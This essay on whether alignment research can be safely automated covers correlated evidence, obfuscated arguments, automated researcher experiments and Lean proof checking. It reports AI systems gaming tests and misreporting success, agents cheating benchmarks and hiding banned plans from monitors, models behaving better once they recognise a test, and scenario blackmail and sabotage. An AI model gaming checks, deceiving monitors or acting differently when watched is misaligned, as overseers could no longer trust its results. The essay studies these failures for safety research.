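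Bowkis and colleagues are concerned with a developer who has honest agents and a convincing body of research but is still wrong. As in the version of obfuscation that affects iterated amplification, the error can arise without an opponent. They set aside the possibility that the first agents are already scheming and sabotage the work, and the possibility that nobody finds a way to align the next generation, in which case the developer would at least know.

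### Tasks that people judge badly

Some research tasks, such as proving a theorem, are crisp, meaning that experts reliably agree on whether someone has done them correctly. Others are fuzzy, meaning that they have no clear criteria of success and reasonable experts may disagree about the result. A fuzzy task can still be easy to supervise. For example, anyone can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, though few could write down how they do it. In hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, human judgement is also systematically flawed. Asking more people doesn't help much, because they tend to be wrong in the same direction.

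Alignment has many of these tasks because researchers can't measure what they care about. They can't find out whether a powerful system would do serious harm without giving it the chance to. Instead they study substitutes, such as honesty tests, probes that read a network's internal activity, and weaker models trained to misbehave. Someone then has to decide what the results imply about the real system. Researchers working to make AI more capable have an easier time because they can train a model, run a benchmark, adjust the training and repeat.

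Other such tasks are combining many results into one estimate and deciding which lines of research deserve more effort. In the early stages of the plan, people would do most of this work, while agents ran experiments and improved scores on measures that people had chosen. Even then, the agents would make many small judgements, such as which behaviours to look for in a test and how to interpret a transcript. Later, the agents would invent the measures themselves and write the safety assessments, increasingly using concepts that people don't know. Human researchers would then be like a funding body reading reports from its grant holders. A flaw in one of the agents' measures would affect every study that used it.

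### Why an AI's errors may be harder to spot

Human researchers also get these tasks wrong, but Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect that reviewers will miss more of an AI's errors than of a colleague's.

- Training rewards agents for work that people approve of. It removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they don't.
- Agents make mistakes that people wouldn't. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the purpose of a test to the model taking it. Such a mistake may be easy to correct, but a reviewer may not think to look for it.
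- Agents share weights, training data and training methods, so they tend to make the same errors.
- Agents produce much more research. Reviewers have to hurry, and there are more hidden connections between results to keep track of.
- A method for aligning a superintelligent system may rest on arguments that people can't follow, because the arguments use unfamiliar concepts or patterns learned from vast amounts of data.

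The point about approval is the most convincing, because it follows from how developers train the agents and applies wherever approval and correctness differ. The point about arguments beyond human understanding is a guess about future systems. The paper cites convincing but false proofs, exaggerated claims about unfinished work, and cheating on tests as evidence that models already make errors in complex work. Given impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. But investigators caught these cases, and Bowkis and colleagues agree that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch. The figures don't measure how many errors get past a careful reviewer.

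*Preparing for Automated Alignment* describes a proposal to test this directly by giving safety researchers faulty AI outputs, without telling them which were faulty, and counting how many flaws they found. Researchers who missed simple flaws would probably not find complicated ones. The proposal's author has since decided that the design mostly doesn't work in its current form, though a similar one might. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes an effort by a team at Arcadia Impact to sort the failures of automated alignment research by reading agents' logs from real work.

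### Ten papers with one assumption in common

Bowkis and colleagues describe two ways an assessment can go wrong. In an output-level failure, a paper it relies on is wrong. For example, an agent might report that a model is honest when the model had only recognised the honesty test. In an aggregation-level failure, every paper is correct up to the uncertainty it states, but the assessment combines them as if their uncertainties were independent.

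The paper gives the example of ten research papers that each provide evidence that the next agent is not scheming. All ten might assume the persona selection model, a particular theory of why AI assistants behave like people. If the theory is wrong, all ten could be misleading. The paper gives no numbers, so the ones below are invented for illustration.

Suppose the developer begins with a 20% probability that the system schemes. Each study always comes out favourably if the system doesn't scheme, and half the time if it does. All ten come out favourably. If the studies are independent, a scheming system passes all of them with probability (1/2)¹⁰, or 1/1,024. By Bayes' rule, the remaining probability of scheming is

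(0.2 × 1/1,024) ÷ (0.2 × 1/1,024 + 0.8) ≈ 0.0002, or 0.02%.

Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared assumption is false, in which case every study comes out favourably whatever the system is like. A scheming system then passes all ten with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 1/1,024, or about 0.101, and the remaining probability of scheming is

(0.2 × 0.101) ÷ (0.2 × 0.101 + 0.8) ≈ 0.025, or 2.5%.

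The risk is about a hundred times what the developer believed. Reading the papers one at a time would hardly reveal this. When the shared assumption is taken into account, a scheming system passes any single study 55% of the time instead of 50%, so one favourable paper should reduce the probability of scheming from 20% to 12% instead of 11%. If a reviewer used the 55% figure for all ten papers but still combined them as independent, she would get 0.06%, which is about forty times too low. The 2025 proof for prover-estimator debate failed because of the same kind of gap.

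More papers of the same kind don't help, since even a hundred would leave the risk at 2.4%. Two groups of five papers, each group resting on a different assumption with an independent 10% chance of being false, would lower it to about 0.4%. Testing the one shared assumption until its chance of being false fell to 1% would lower the risk to about 0.3%. But the developer has to notice the assumption before doing either.

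Papers can share a weakness because the same model wrote them, the same people reviewed them or they use the same methods. Some of these links are easy to see, as when two papers use the same technique for examining a network. Others show up only when three or more papers are considered together. Similarly, when two fair coins are tossed, the first result, the second result and whether they match are independent in pairs, but any two of them determine the third. Links can also appear suddenly. If a new agent learns to influence its own training, every paper that assumed it couldn't becomes unreliable at the same time.

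A developer could ask an agent to pick out the few papers that matter most, but then the assessment depends on the agent's choice. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using Bayesian networks, as existing work on safety cases does, to map how pieces of evidence depend on one another. They also propose that agents periodically condense a large body of research into a few new studies, which people could check much more thoroughly than a few thousand. A second agent would try to predict the original research's conclusions from the new studies, and the studies would score well if the predictions were right. However, this score rewards agreement with the original conclusions, including any that rest on a false assumption, so the new studies might well repeat that assumption.

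A reader of the paper's forum summary, *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, compared this to the pricing of complex credit products before 2008. Analysts had estimated how likely loans were to default together using data from a period when house prices had only risen. Each model was reasonable by the standards of the time, but the overall position was disastrously wrong. The reader doubted that better methods of combining the evidence would have helped, because nobody involved had a reason to question the framing that determined what counted as evidence.

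### Whether people would believe the papers

Another reader of the summary thought the paper exaggerates the danger of false confidence, because people already know that AI-written work contains mistakes they can't locate and will give it less weight. Millions of AI-written papers might persuade them no more than thousands of human-written ones. The main harm would then be lost productivity, and people would stay closer to their earlier beliefs.

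This is plausible, but whether the discount protects anyone depends on how people apply it. In the ten-paper illustration, suppose a wary developer assumes that a scheming system would pass any one study 80% of the time instead of 50%. Ten favourable papers then leave a risk of 2.6%, which is close to the right answer. A hundred leave a risk of less than one in ten billion, although the right answer is still 2.4%. Trusting each paper less is therefore not enough when agents can always write more. The developer needs to limit how far all the papers together can lower the risk estimate, which is hard without some idea of what they have in common.

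### Whether research would correct itself

An obvious objection is that human science has always been full of errors and has made progress anyway. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed, without good evidence, in the luminiferous aether, a medium supposed to carry light waves. Michelson and Morley's experiments of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity of 1905 ended that belief. If later work usually exposes earlier mistakes, perhaps reviewers don't have to catch them all.

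Bowkis and colleagues accept the history but reply that this process works well where people can easily test a hypothesis, as in physics, and less well in fields such as psychology. In alignment, the test that would expose an overoptimistic assessment is deploying the system, and a misaligned system may do damage before anyone corrects the assessment. They conclude that agents must get these assessments right the first time.

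The reply is strong for the final decision to deploy but weaker for the research leading up to it, because people can test much of that research safely. Researchers can try a method on models too weak to do serious damage, or plant a flaw in a model and see whether the method finds it. Bowkis and colleagues agree that such tests are possible but think that what works on weaker models may fail beyond human level. The disagreement is therefore about how much we can infer about a stronger system from a result on a weaker one, which is itself a fuzzy judgement that a developer has to make again for each generation of models.

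A commenter on the summary who works on verifying physical AI systems also thought the paper draws the category of unsupervisable tasks too broadly. Engineers in that field can measure which situations their tests have covered and whether the system behaved acceptably in them, and they have methods for finding situations they missed. The commenter thought the remaining problem is mostly that a system may behave differently because someone is measuring it. But the commenter also said these methods don't help combine correlated evidence or show whether a test is relevant to alignment.

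Experiments on automated researchers have so far been limited to what people can measure. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), which covers ten such failures, acknowledges, citing Bowkis and colleagues, that its results may not extend to open-ended research.

### When to trust AI research

Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025), shares many of these worries but is more hopeful. He points out that we can evaluate research by examining it or by examining how it was produced. We usually do both with a human colleague, since we have good evidence that she is trying to do good work and not just to please us. This evidence is harder to get for an AI system, so we have to rely more on examining the research itself.

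How well we can judge the research depends on the field. Some work aims to improve a number, such as a model's error in predicting text. Ordinary empirical science requires more interpretation, but experiments keep correcting it, and Carlsmith thinks people have a good record of evaluating it. In what he calls conceptual research, neither experiments nor formal methods help much, and people can only think and argue. His main examples are philosophy and futurism, where he thinks our record is fairly poor. He places much of alignment in the empirical group and suggests automating that part first. Large numbers of automated researchers could then test ways of checking the rest.

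Carlsmith's position is closer to that of Bowkis and colleagues than this suggests. He says that a safety case is partly conceptual, because it requires "stitching together diverse sources of empirical evidence" into an accurate estimate of risk. This task goes wrong in the ten-paper example. He hopes that people can do most of it themselves, without much AI help, for the first system that matches top human experts at alignment research. But people can also overlook a shared assumption, and the more of the empirical work they automate, the more papers they will have to combine.

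In the comments on *Can we safely automate alignment research*, a reader argued that even ordinary science depends on conceptual work. The reader had found two figures for how long the brain takes to reabsorb certain chemical messengers, about 1 millisecond and about 10. Repeating the experiments would have confirmed both. The reader explained that one of the experiments wasn't measuring reabsorption and had relied on an unstated assumption, apparently that a messenger has been reabsorbed once it has cleared the gap between two cells. Carlsmith answered that if an AI suggested this explanation, researchers could probably test it.

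The reader replied that this works only for suggestions the AI makes. Suppose a researcher asks an AI whether a paper is missing anything important. She can usually check a gap that it names, but if it says the paper looks good, she has nothing to check. Carlsmith thought this problem was no harder than getting an AI to suggest a better network design, which companies have strong commercial reasons to solve. He may be right about the difficulty, but a company that misses a better design only loses some efficiency, whereas a gap in a safety assessment could lead it to deploy a dangerous system. Carlsmith allows that evaluation failures in other fields may matter less.

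The plan that Bowkis and colleagues criticise is also modelled on Clymer's 2025 plan, which uses a relative standard. A developer should hand research over when the agents are more capable than the people they replace and at least as trustworthy. To test capability, the developer could keep a year or two of research out of the training data and see whether the agents rediscover it. To establish trust, the developer needs good reason to think that the agents will behave as well during the real work as they did in tests. This standard is easier to meet than one that requires perfection, but agents could meet it and still produce a badly mistaken safety assessment if people would have made the same mistake.

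Clymer also considers how people could review more research than they can read. If agents complete 10,000 four-hour tasks a day, a person approving the results can't really check them. He proposes that the agents write their research as a set of small documents, each stating its assumptions and checkable without reading the rest. Reviewers would read samples and ask whether the agents had considered particular objections.

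The limits of random checking apply here. A reviewer who reads 100 of 10,000 documents has a 1% chance of finding a fatal flaw that appears in only one of them. If many documents state the same assumption, the reviewer will see it repeatedly and may start to question it, but an assumption that nobody has noticed won't be stated in any of them. Clymer sees a related danger in relying on many copies of one model, since they could all come to believe the same bad idea. He therefore asks that the agents' failures be no more correlated than those of people.

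### Whether these are obfuscated arguments

Bowkis and colleagues never use the term "obfuscated argument," and their references include neither the 2020 post nor the paper on prover-estimator debate. They must have known about the problem, because Irving gave feedback on drafts of the post and is an author of the later paper. They even suggest that debate might expose a flawed piece of research "by evaluating a single load-bearing node," a hope that obfuscated arguments undermine. Their own doubts about debate are that its subtasks would still require difficult judgements and that it has no good way to recombine correlated evidence.

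The five conditions for an obfuscated argument fit their two kinds of failure unevenly.

| Condition | Mistaken judgement in a paper | Hidden link between papers |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The conclusion is false | Yes, if the assessment depends on that paper | The stated risk is too low, but the system may still be safe |
| 2. A few flawed steps bring the argument down | Sometimes, but the errors may also be common | Every paper may be correct; the flaw is in how they are combined |
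| 3. Random checks are unlikely to find the flaw | Only if flawed papers are rare among many | Yes, if the checks cover one paper at a time |
| 4. Neither the author nor an equally able critic can locate the flaw | Not shown | Not shown |
| 5. The judge can't tell the argument from an honest one | Yes | Yes |

The fifth condition fits AI-written alignment research best. An AI's report that a paper looks good is weak evidence unless somebody can show that the AI would have found a flaw if there had been one. Barnes and Christiano's honest debater faced the same difficulty when she tried to use her opponent's failure to find a mistake as evidence for her argument.

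The fourth condition is the main difference. Bowkis and colleagues expect both people and agents to miss errors, but they don't argue that finding the errors would take more computation than an agent has. Some of the errors they describe, like the badly named file, would be easy to find for anyone who thought to look. A copy of the same model might well miss the same errors, but the reason would be a shared blind spot, and the search need not be hard. Another difference is that the honest debater in the 2020 debates knew the conclusion was false and could at least warn the judge, whereas nobody in the ten-paper example suspects that anything is wrong.

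Enough computing power to check every step would help against an obfuscated argument. More of the same checking does little against a shared blind spot, where a reviewer with different training or an experiment that doesn't rest on the same assumption would help more.

True obfuscation could still occur in AI-written research. It is most likely when people can't follow the agents' reasoning, which is the last case Bowkis and colleagues mention. Barnes and Christiano warned that if an argument were expanded enough for laypeople to follow, even the model that wrote it might be unable to find the errors. An agent asked to justify an alignment method to human reviewers might have the same problem. Bowkis and colleagues say that errors in such arguments could be impossible to identify, but they don't discuss how hard it would be for the agent itself to find them.

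The problem of correlated evidence has a separate history from obfuscation. In an appendix, Barnes and Christiano list "dependent answers," where the probability of one answer depends on another, among the problems their debate rules already had a mechanism to address, while obfuscation remained unsolved. Bowkis and colleagues trace their concern about correlated uncertainty to Christiano's 2020 proposal, *Learning the prior*. Barnes and Christiano mention the same proposal as a possible way to trust what a model has learned from data when no argument is short enough to check. The two problems may therefore share a remedy, but neither is a version of the other.

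Two plans from 2025 discuss obfuscated arguments by name. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* treats them as a difficulty for debate in general. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, which Buhl, Pfau and Irving also worked on, is closer to the problem of reviewing AI-written research. It concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might produce false results. It considers how obfuscated arguments could weaken the debates that train the agent to be honest.

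Prover-estimator debate may also handle correlated evidence better than Bowkis and colleagues suggest, because Bob gives probabilities for every combination of subclaims and so can say that ten papers are likely to fail together. But in practice a claim can be split into only a few subclaims at a time, and ten would probably be too many. There is also no obvious rule for deciding whether a system is scheming, even given which of the ten papers are right. And if a leaf is about how well the results of an experiment on a small model apply to a much more capable one, the judge may well get it wrong.

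## The view that measured results can replace checking the argument

Bowkis and colleagues assume that somebody has to judge AI-written research, mostly by reading it. A more hopeful view is that much of this research doesn't need such judgement. If an agent proposes a training method to make a model lie less, a developer can train a model that way and count its lies. The count doesn't change if the agent's reasons for expecting the method to work are mistaken or too long for anyone to follow.

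### Why evaluation might be easier

Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, gave the general argument in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). He wanted AI systems to produce most alignment research while people focused on evaluating it, because evaluating work usually takes far less effort than producing it. For example, finding values for a thousand variables that satisfy a long list of logical constraints can take a very long search, but anyone can check a proposed solution by substituting the values. People can also tell which of two smartphones is better without being able to build one.

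Leike's evidence about research comes from NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. By his estimate, a paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write and about 12 hours to review, yet review committees agreed on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would still agree 62.5% of the time (0.25² + 0.75²). Agreement also doesn't show that the committees were right, and Bowkis and colleagues worry most about tasks on which reviewers make the same mistakes. Leike concluded only that the principle seems to hold at least for writing a paper that gets into NeurIPS.

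He also gave exceptions. It is easy to encrypt a picture of a dog but very hard to tell whether a file is an encrypted picture of a dog. A malicious AI system could plant a hidden flaw in a model by controlling only the random numbers used in training, and a reviewer who didn't know this was possible would miss it. If reviewers can't safely run a piece of code, rewriting it may be easier than finding out whether it contains something hidden. Obfuscated arguments belong among these exceptions because a debater can build one more easily than anyone can find its flaw.

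A reader of *A minimal viable product for alignment*, an earlier post about Leike's plan, objected that choosing research because it looks promising to reviewers also favours research that fools them. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it. Leike accepts that this will eventually happen to any measure, but thinks an imperfect one can be useful for a while.

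By the time Leike wrote *Alignment is not solved* (2026), several areas of alignment research had such measures. In automated auditing, one model tries to provoke another into misbehaving and a third judges the transcript. Automated attackers can test the safeguards around a model in a similar way. For other areas, Leike suggests writing a scoring guide, letting agents optimise for it, and rewriting it until it is hard to exploit. He concedes that his team made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks despite working on them for much of 2025, and that automated alignment research is such a task. But he thinks agents can do much of the measurable work.

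One reader replied that fuzzy judgement can't be separated from the rest. An agent writing code for an experiment makes dozens of small judgements, such as what to plot and which patterns to report. Leike answered that most of these don't matter much. That is probably true, but the choice of what to measure does matter, and no score can settle it.

### Nine agents and a single score

Two experiments from 2026 show how far agents can get when they have a score to improve. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had agents look for methods of training a strong model using only a weaker model's labels. This setup stands in for people supervising systems more capable than themselves. The score is the share of the performance gap that a method recovers. If the weak model is right 60% of the time and the strong model would be right 80% of the time after training on correct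 labels, a method that gets the strong model to 75% scores 0.75.

The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a score of 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, sharing results through a forum. Each started from a different, deliberately vague suggestion. They reached 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000.

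One of their simpler methods, which scored 0.68, trains the strong model first on the half of the examples where the weak model is most confident, then on all of them at a lower learning rate. The justification, from information theory, is that confident labels should mark examples with more structure and less noise. A reader can reject this justification and still accept the score, which is a real advantage over having to check an argument when the claim is about this task and these two models.

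The advantage shrinks as the claim gets broader. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method scored 0.94 on a mathematics task and 0.47 on a coding task, but the second-best worsened performance on the coding task. When the researchers tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training systems, the improvement was within the noise. They had tried only one method and suspected they had not adapted it well.

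The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. On the mathematics task, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually correct, so it ignored the weak model. On the coding task, agents ran the programs they were supposed to be judging. Others worked out hidden test labels by changing one prediction at a time and seeing whether the score rose. Wen and colleagues had predicted none of this, although they had worked hard to make the tasks difficult to game.

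Some of these shortcuts also worked on test data from a different source, because the same pattern appeared there. A held-out test exposes a shortcut only if the shortcut fails on it, so even with a single objective score, someone had to look at how the agents got it. The researchers caught and disqualified the cheating entries, and Anthropic concluded that people need to inspect both the results and the methods of automated researchers. Inspecting the methods was practical because they were still understandable, and checking them took much less time than inventing them would have.

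### Ten alignment failures

The second experiment is closer to what a developer would want from automated alignment research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han, Wen and Kirchner had agents try to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. For each kind, they picked a model with a lot of room for improvement. The first version of the paper, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, reports how much of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score the best method closed.

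| Failure | What the model does | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | States something it privately knows is false when under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the data it is processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request in disguise | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
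| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that a given source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

For each failure, four agents first surveyed the literature. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent chose a method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. One monitor checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as using benchmark data or copying a stronger model's answers, and another checked that the paper matched the code. The agent then trained the model for about half an hour on one GPU, and a separate program scored it on three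 to five benchmarks.

The overall score was the geometric mean of the gaps closed. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and 5% on a third would score 32%, although its ordinary average would be 55%. A method that closed none of the gap on one benchmark scored zero, however well it did on the others. This discouraged agents from improving one easy benchmark at the expense of the rest. The precaution seems to have mattered, because agents that optimised a single benchmark found methods that didn't generalise.

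The researchers checked the results in three further ways. The top method beat the untrained model for all ten failures on a benchmark the agents never saw. The gains also held on models up to 4.7 times larger. An auditing tool called Petri generated new scenarios and held conversations of up to five turns with each model, and the trained models did better for almost every failure and conversation length.

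These checks are stronger than those in most published work on new training methods, but they stay fairly close to the original tests. The researchers required each hidden benchmark to test the same mechanism as the visible ones. For example, lying under pressure is a different problem from lying on instruction, and the deception benchmarks covered only the first.

Twenty-eight people with at least a year's experience in AI safety research proposed 30 ideas for seven of the failures, spending up to eight hours on each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The best human idea closed 10% of the gap for jailbreaks and 12% for sycophancy. But the people submitted one idea and never saw how it did, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts, so Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues don't treat the results as a direct comparison.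 They also started 30 new runs from the human ideas, and these did about as well as runs in which the agents chose their own direction.

They describe this kind of work as "comparatively safe to automate" because tests chosen in advance decide whether a fix works, rather than the open-ended human judgement that worries Bowkis and colleagues. The first version of the paper made the stronger claim that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decides. The later wording is more accurate, because people chose the benchmarks after reading roughly 25 examples and 25 responses from each candidate, and language models grade some of the benchmarks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both the auditor and the judge in Petri, so a blind spot that Claude models share could affect the method and its grade.

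The test for side effects shows how much a result depends on the details of the measure. The researchers rejected any method that significantly reduced a model's general ability. The first version of the paper reported that the chosen methods preserved this ability, which the revised version changed to "largely" preserved. The ability to follow instructions fell for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The test missed these drops because, with 200 questions, it could only detect drops of more than about 11 to 13 points.

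Another monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. Most of these agents had resubmitted an unchanged model so that noise might raise its score, but eight had tried to disguise a banned plan from the reviewer. Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its failure. The researchers note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and that an agent more intent on a high score might manipulate the evaluation itself.

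They also tried something closer to the plan that Bowkis and colleagues criticise. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. It closed 65% of the gap with only about 2,400 training examples, while the released model, after Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%. But here the agents were optimising the Petri audit, so the audit was no longer an independent check.

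### From a score to a safe model

A claim that a method produces a certain score is easy to check, since anyone with the code and a GPU can rerun the method. Mistakes in the reasoning behind the method wouldn't change the score. But a developer wants to know whether the model is safe to use, and inferring that from the score requires further assumptions.

One assumption behind this view is that an improvement on the test reflects an improvement elsewhere. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied models that sometimes blackmailed an engineer, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime when a fictional scenario gave them a reason to. They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in similar scenarios, which only reduced the rate of misbehaviour from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included good ethical reasoning, the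 rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much data it fell to about 1%.

They then trained a model on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives advice. These look much less like the test, but about 3 million tokens of them had the same effect as 85 million of the earlier scenarios. In a broader audit, the model trained on advice did best of all those compared, while training on scenarios like the test had not reduced misbehaviour.

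A developer who saw only the two scores of about 1% couldn't have told these models apart. Knowing how each was trained would have helped, because a low score means less when the training closely resembled the test. Kutasov and colleagues warn that such training can make misalignment harder to detect without doing much to reduce it. So whether a low score is evidence of safety depends partly on the training method, even though the score was supposed to make knowing the method unnecessary. The developer needs to know what the method trains on, but doesn't need to follow all the reasoning behind it. Ten of the cheating agents in the study of alignment failures had built training data that copied a benchmark's format.

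This complicates one of Leike's examples. He points out that misbehaviour in these scenarios fell to essentially zero with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and has stayed there since. But Anthropic had trained that model on similar scenarios, and Kutasov and colleagues found that in situations far from its training it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5. The result therefore adds little support to Leike's broader claim. That claim may still be right, since he has other evidence of progress, including audits in which Sonnet 4.5 did much better than its predecessors.

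Another assumption is that a model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda gave Sonnet 4.5 as an example of a model that scored 0% on misalignment tests because it had realised they were tests. Leike thinks this has a fairly small effect compared with overall progress. His best evidence is that when Anthropic removed a dataset that had made Claude Opus 4.5 more likely to recognise tests, the model became less aware of them and less misaligned. This is good evidence about one model, but it came from examining the training data and the model's internals, and the test score alone could not have provided it.

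The conclusion also depends on how severe misalignment must be before researchers count it. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) compared models trained to have a particular character with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. None of the models showed egregious misalignment on a standard test, but subtle misalignment appeared in 15% to 40.5% of the character-trained models' answers, depending on the kind of training, compared with 1% for gpt-oss-20b. The paper's main text reports only egregious misalignment for this test, so it doesn't show this difference.

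Finally, the tests have to cover the failures that matter. Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues acknowledge that an agent has nothing to optimise when a failure is too new or too rare to have a benchmark, and that some failures may appear only after days of work. In July 2026, Anthropic published case studies of models from several developers sabotaging code, assisting fraud and falsifying labels used to monitor AI. A low rate of blackmail in older scenarios would not have ruled these out. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) describes a similar problem with training at Anthropic: alignment training "often generalizes poorly," and attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey is also concerned that models' outputs and written reasoning will reveal less as models do more of their thinking internally, which would weaken audits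 that rely on transcripts.

The argument from score to safety isn't obfuscated, despite these assumptions, because it has only a few steps and critics can say which ones they doubt. The harder part is getting evidence about those steps. A developer can test whether a gain survives in a larger model or after more training, but can't test for failures that nobody has thought of. Adding benchmarks helps little if they all rely on the assumption that the model behaves the same when it isn't being tested, as with the ten papers that shared one assumption.

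Leike expects measurement to become harder to rely on as models improve. Once people can't understand what a model is doing, he writes, researchers will be trying to raise a score they can't inspect or fully trust. He proposes first building a model about as good as people at alignment research, then letting it work out how to align more capable systems. He expects people to be able to understand that model's research because it is in their own field. So his plan still depends on people checking the argument, at least for this first model.

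## The view that proof checkers remove the problem for mathematics

Leike's plan still needs people to check arguments, but in mathematics a computer can check them. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs in such detail that a small program, the kernel, can test every step. It therefore doesn't need to sample steps or rely on a critic to find the bad one. If this works, obfuscated arguments don't threaten mathematics, however long AI-written proofs become.

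### How Lean checks a proof

In Lean, an author starts by writing the theorem's statement as code. The statement relies on definitions, which fix what words like "prime" mean, and everything rests on three standard axioms, which Lean accepts without proof. One treats two claims as equal if each implies the other, one lets a proof pick an element from any nonempty collection, and one concerns grouping equivalent objects.

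The proof is a long expression called a proof term. If p is a proof of A, and q is a proof that A implies F, then "q p", meaning q applied to p, is a proof of F. The kernel determines what p and q prove, and rejects the term unless p proves exactly the premise of q. It checks the whole proof this way, then tests whether the result matches the statement.

Hardly anyone writes proof terms by hand. Authors use tactics, which are commands that search for pieces of the term or assemble them. The kernel checks only the finished term, so the check still works even if the tactics are full of bugs or the author is careless or dishonest.

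The earlier argument has 1,024 leaves, and exactly one is false. A judge who checks 100 at random will usually miss it. The kernel accepts the argument only if every leaf has a proof, and the false one has none. An argument with a million leaves takes about a thousand times as much checking, but the kernel still finds the false one.

In practice, the author would often get stuck earlier. The debater who claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above X doesn't know which claim is false, so she can't prove the true one either. At best, she can add both claims as axioms. Lean would then accept her conclusion, but a one-line command that lists every axiom a theorem depends on would show both claims.

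With a proof checker, an obfuscated argument fails because it is no longer too large to check. Since 2020, AI has become able to write out far longer arguments in full.

Long proofs still take computing time and memory to check. Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) describes Anthropic's 13-million-line formalisation of a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The blogger's computer ran out of memory, and compiling the code took a borrowed machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026), by Lean's creator, de Moura, mentions another project of more than 50 million lines and proposals for libraries of over a billion. He says that the current way of running outside checkers won't scale to that size. An obfuscated argument is still worse than a check that is too big to finish, because everyone knows when a check hasn't finished,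 but the judge can't tell that the argument is missing anything.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The largest test so far came in November 2026. The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis says that all its other zeros have real part ½. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's AI model, Claude. Maier (2026) pointed out in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that there was no paper, only a four-page note and the Lean code. At one line a second for eight hours a day, reading the code's 17 million lines would take more than a year and a half.

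Lean's users certified the proof the next day. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) goes through four questions that Xena had set out nine days earlier.

1. **Is the formal statement right?** Alpöge didn't write it. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, where experts had vetted it. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) reports the project that produced it.
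2. **Does the code compile?** Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof.
3. **Does the code prove that statement?** Volunteers put the statement in a separate file that relied only on Mathlib. Two independent tools compared it with Alpöge's theorem and found that they matched.
4. **Is the proof valid?** Lean's own kernel accepted it, and so did several checkers that other people had written in different programming languages. These ran on an inert export of the proof, so malicious code hidden in the original files couldn't interfere.

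Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, ran separate checks. His *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that all 175,187 files compiled and that the theorems depended only on the three standard axioms. The official kernel accepted every file. An independent kernel called nanoda then checked the 1,484,729 definitions and theorems that the results rely on and found no errors.

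On 25 November, Luke Sernau, with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. Its theorem statements are identical to the original's. It passed all six kernels that Rubinstein tried, in a five-hour run.

Claude found the proof and wrote one of the checkers, and Rubinstein used Claude Code to run his tests. This kind of overlap was the whole problem in the example of ten papers that shared one assumption. It matters much less here because the official kernel and nanoda, which the programmer Chris Bailey wrote, also accepted the proof, and anyone can rerun the scripts.

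Some results don't need any of this machinery. A polynomial map takes a point to another point using polynomial formulas, and its Jacobian determinant measures how much it stretches volume near each point. For example, the map that takes (x, y) to (x + y², y) has determinant 1 everywhere, and the formulas (x − y², y) undo it. According to the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, some polynomial map undoes the original one whenever the determinant is the same nonzero constant everywhere. In July 2026, a short social-media post announced a counterexample found with AI. To check such a counterexample, one multiplies out the determinant and confirms that it is a nonzero constant, then confirms that two different points land in the same place, which can't happen if the map can be undone. A computer algebra program can do this regardless of how the map was found.

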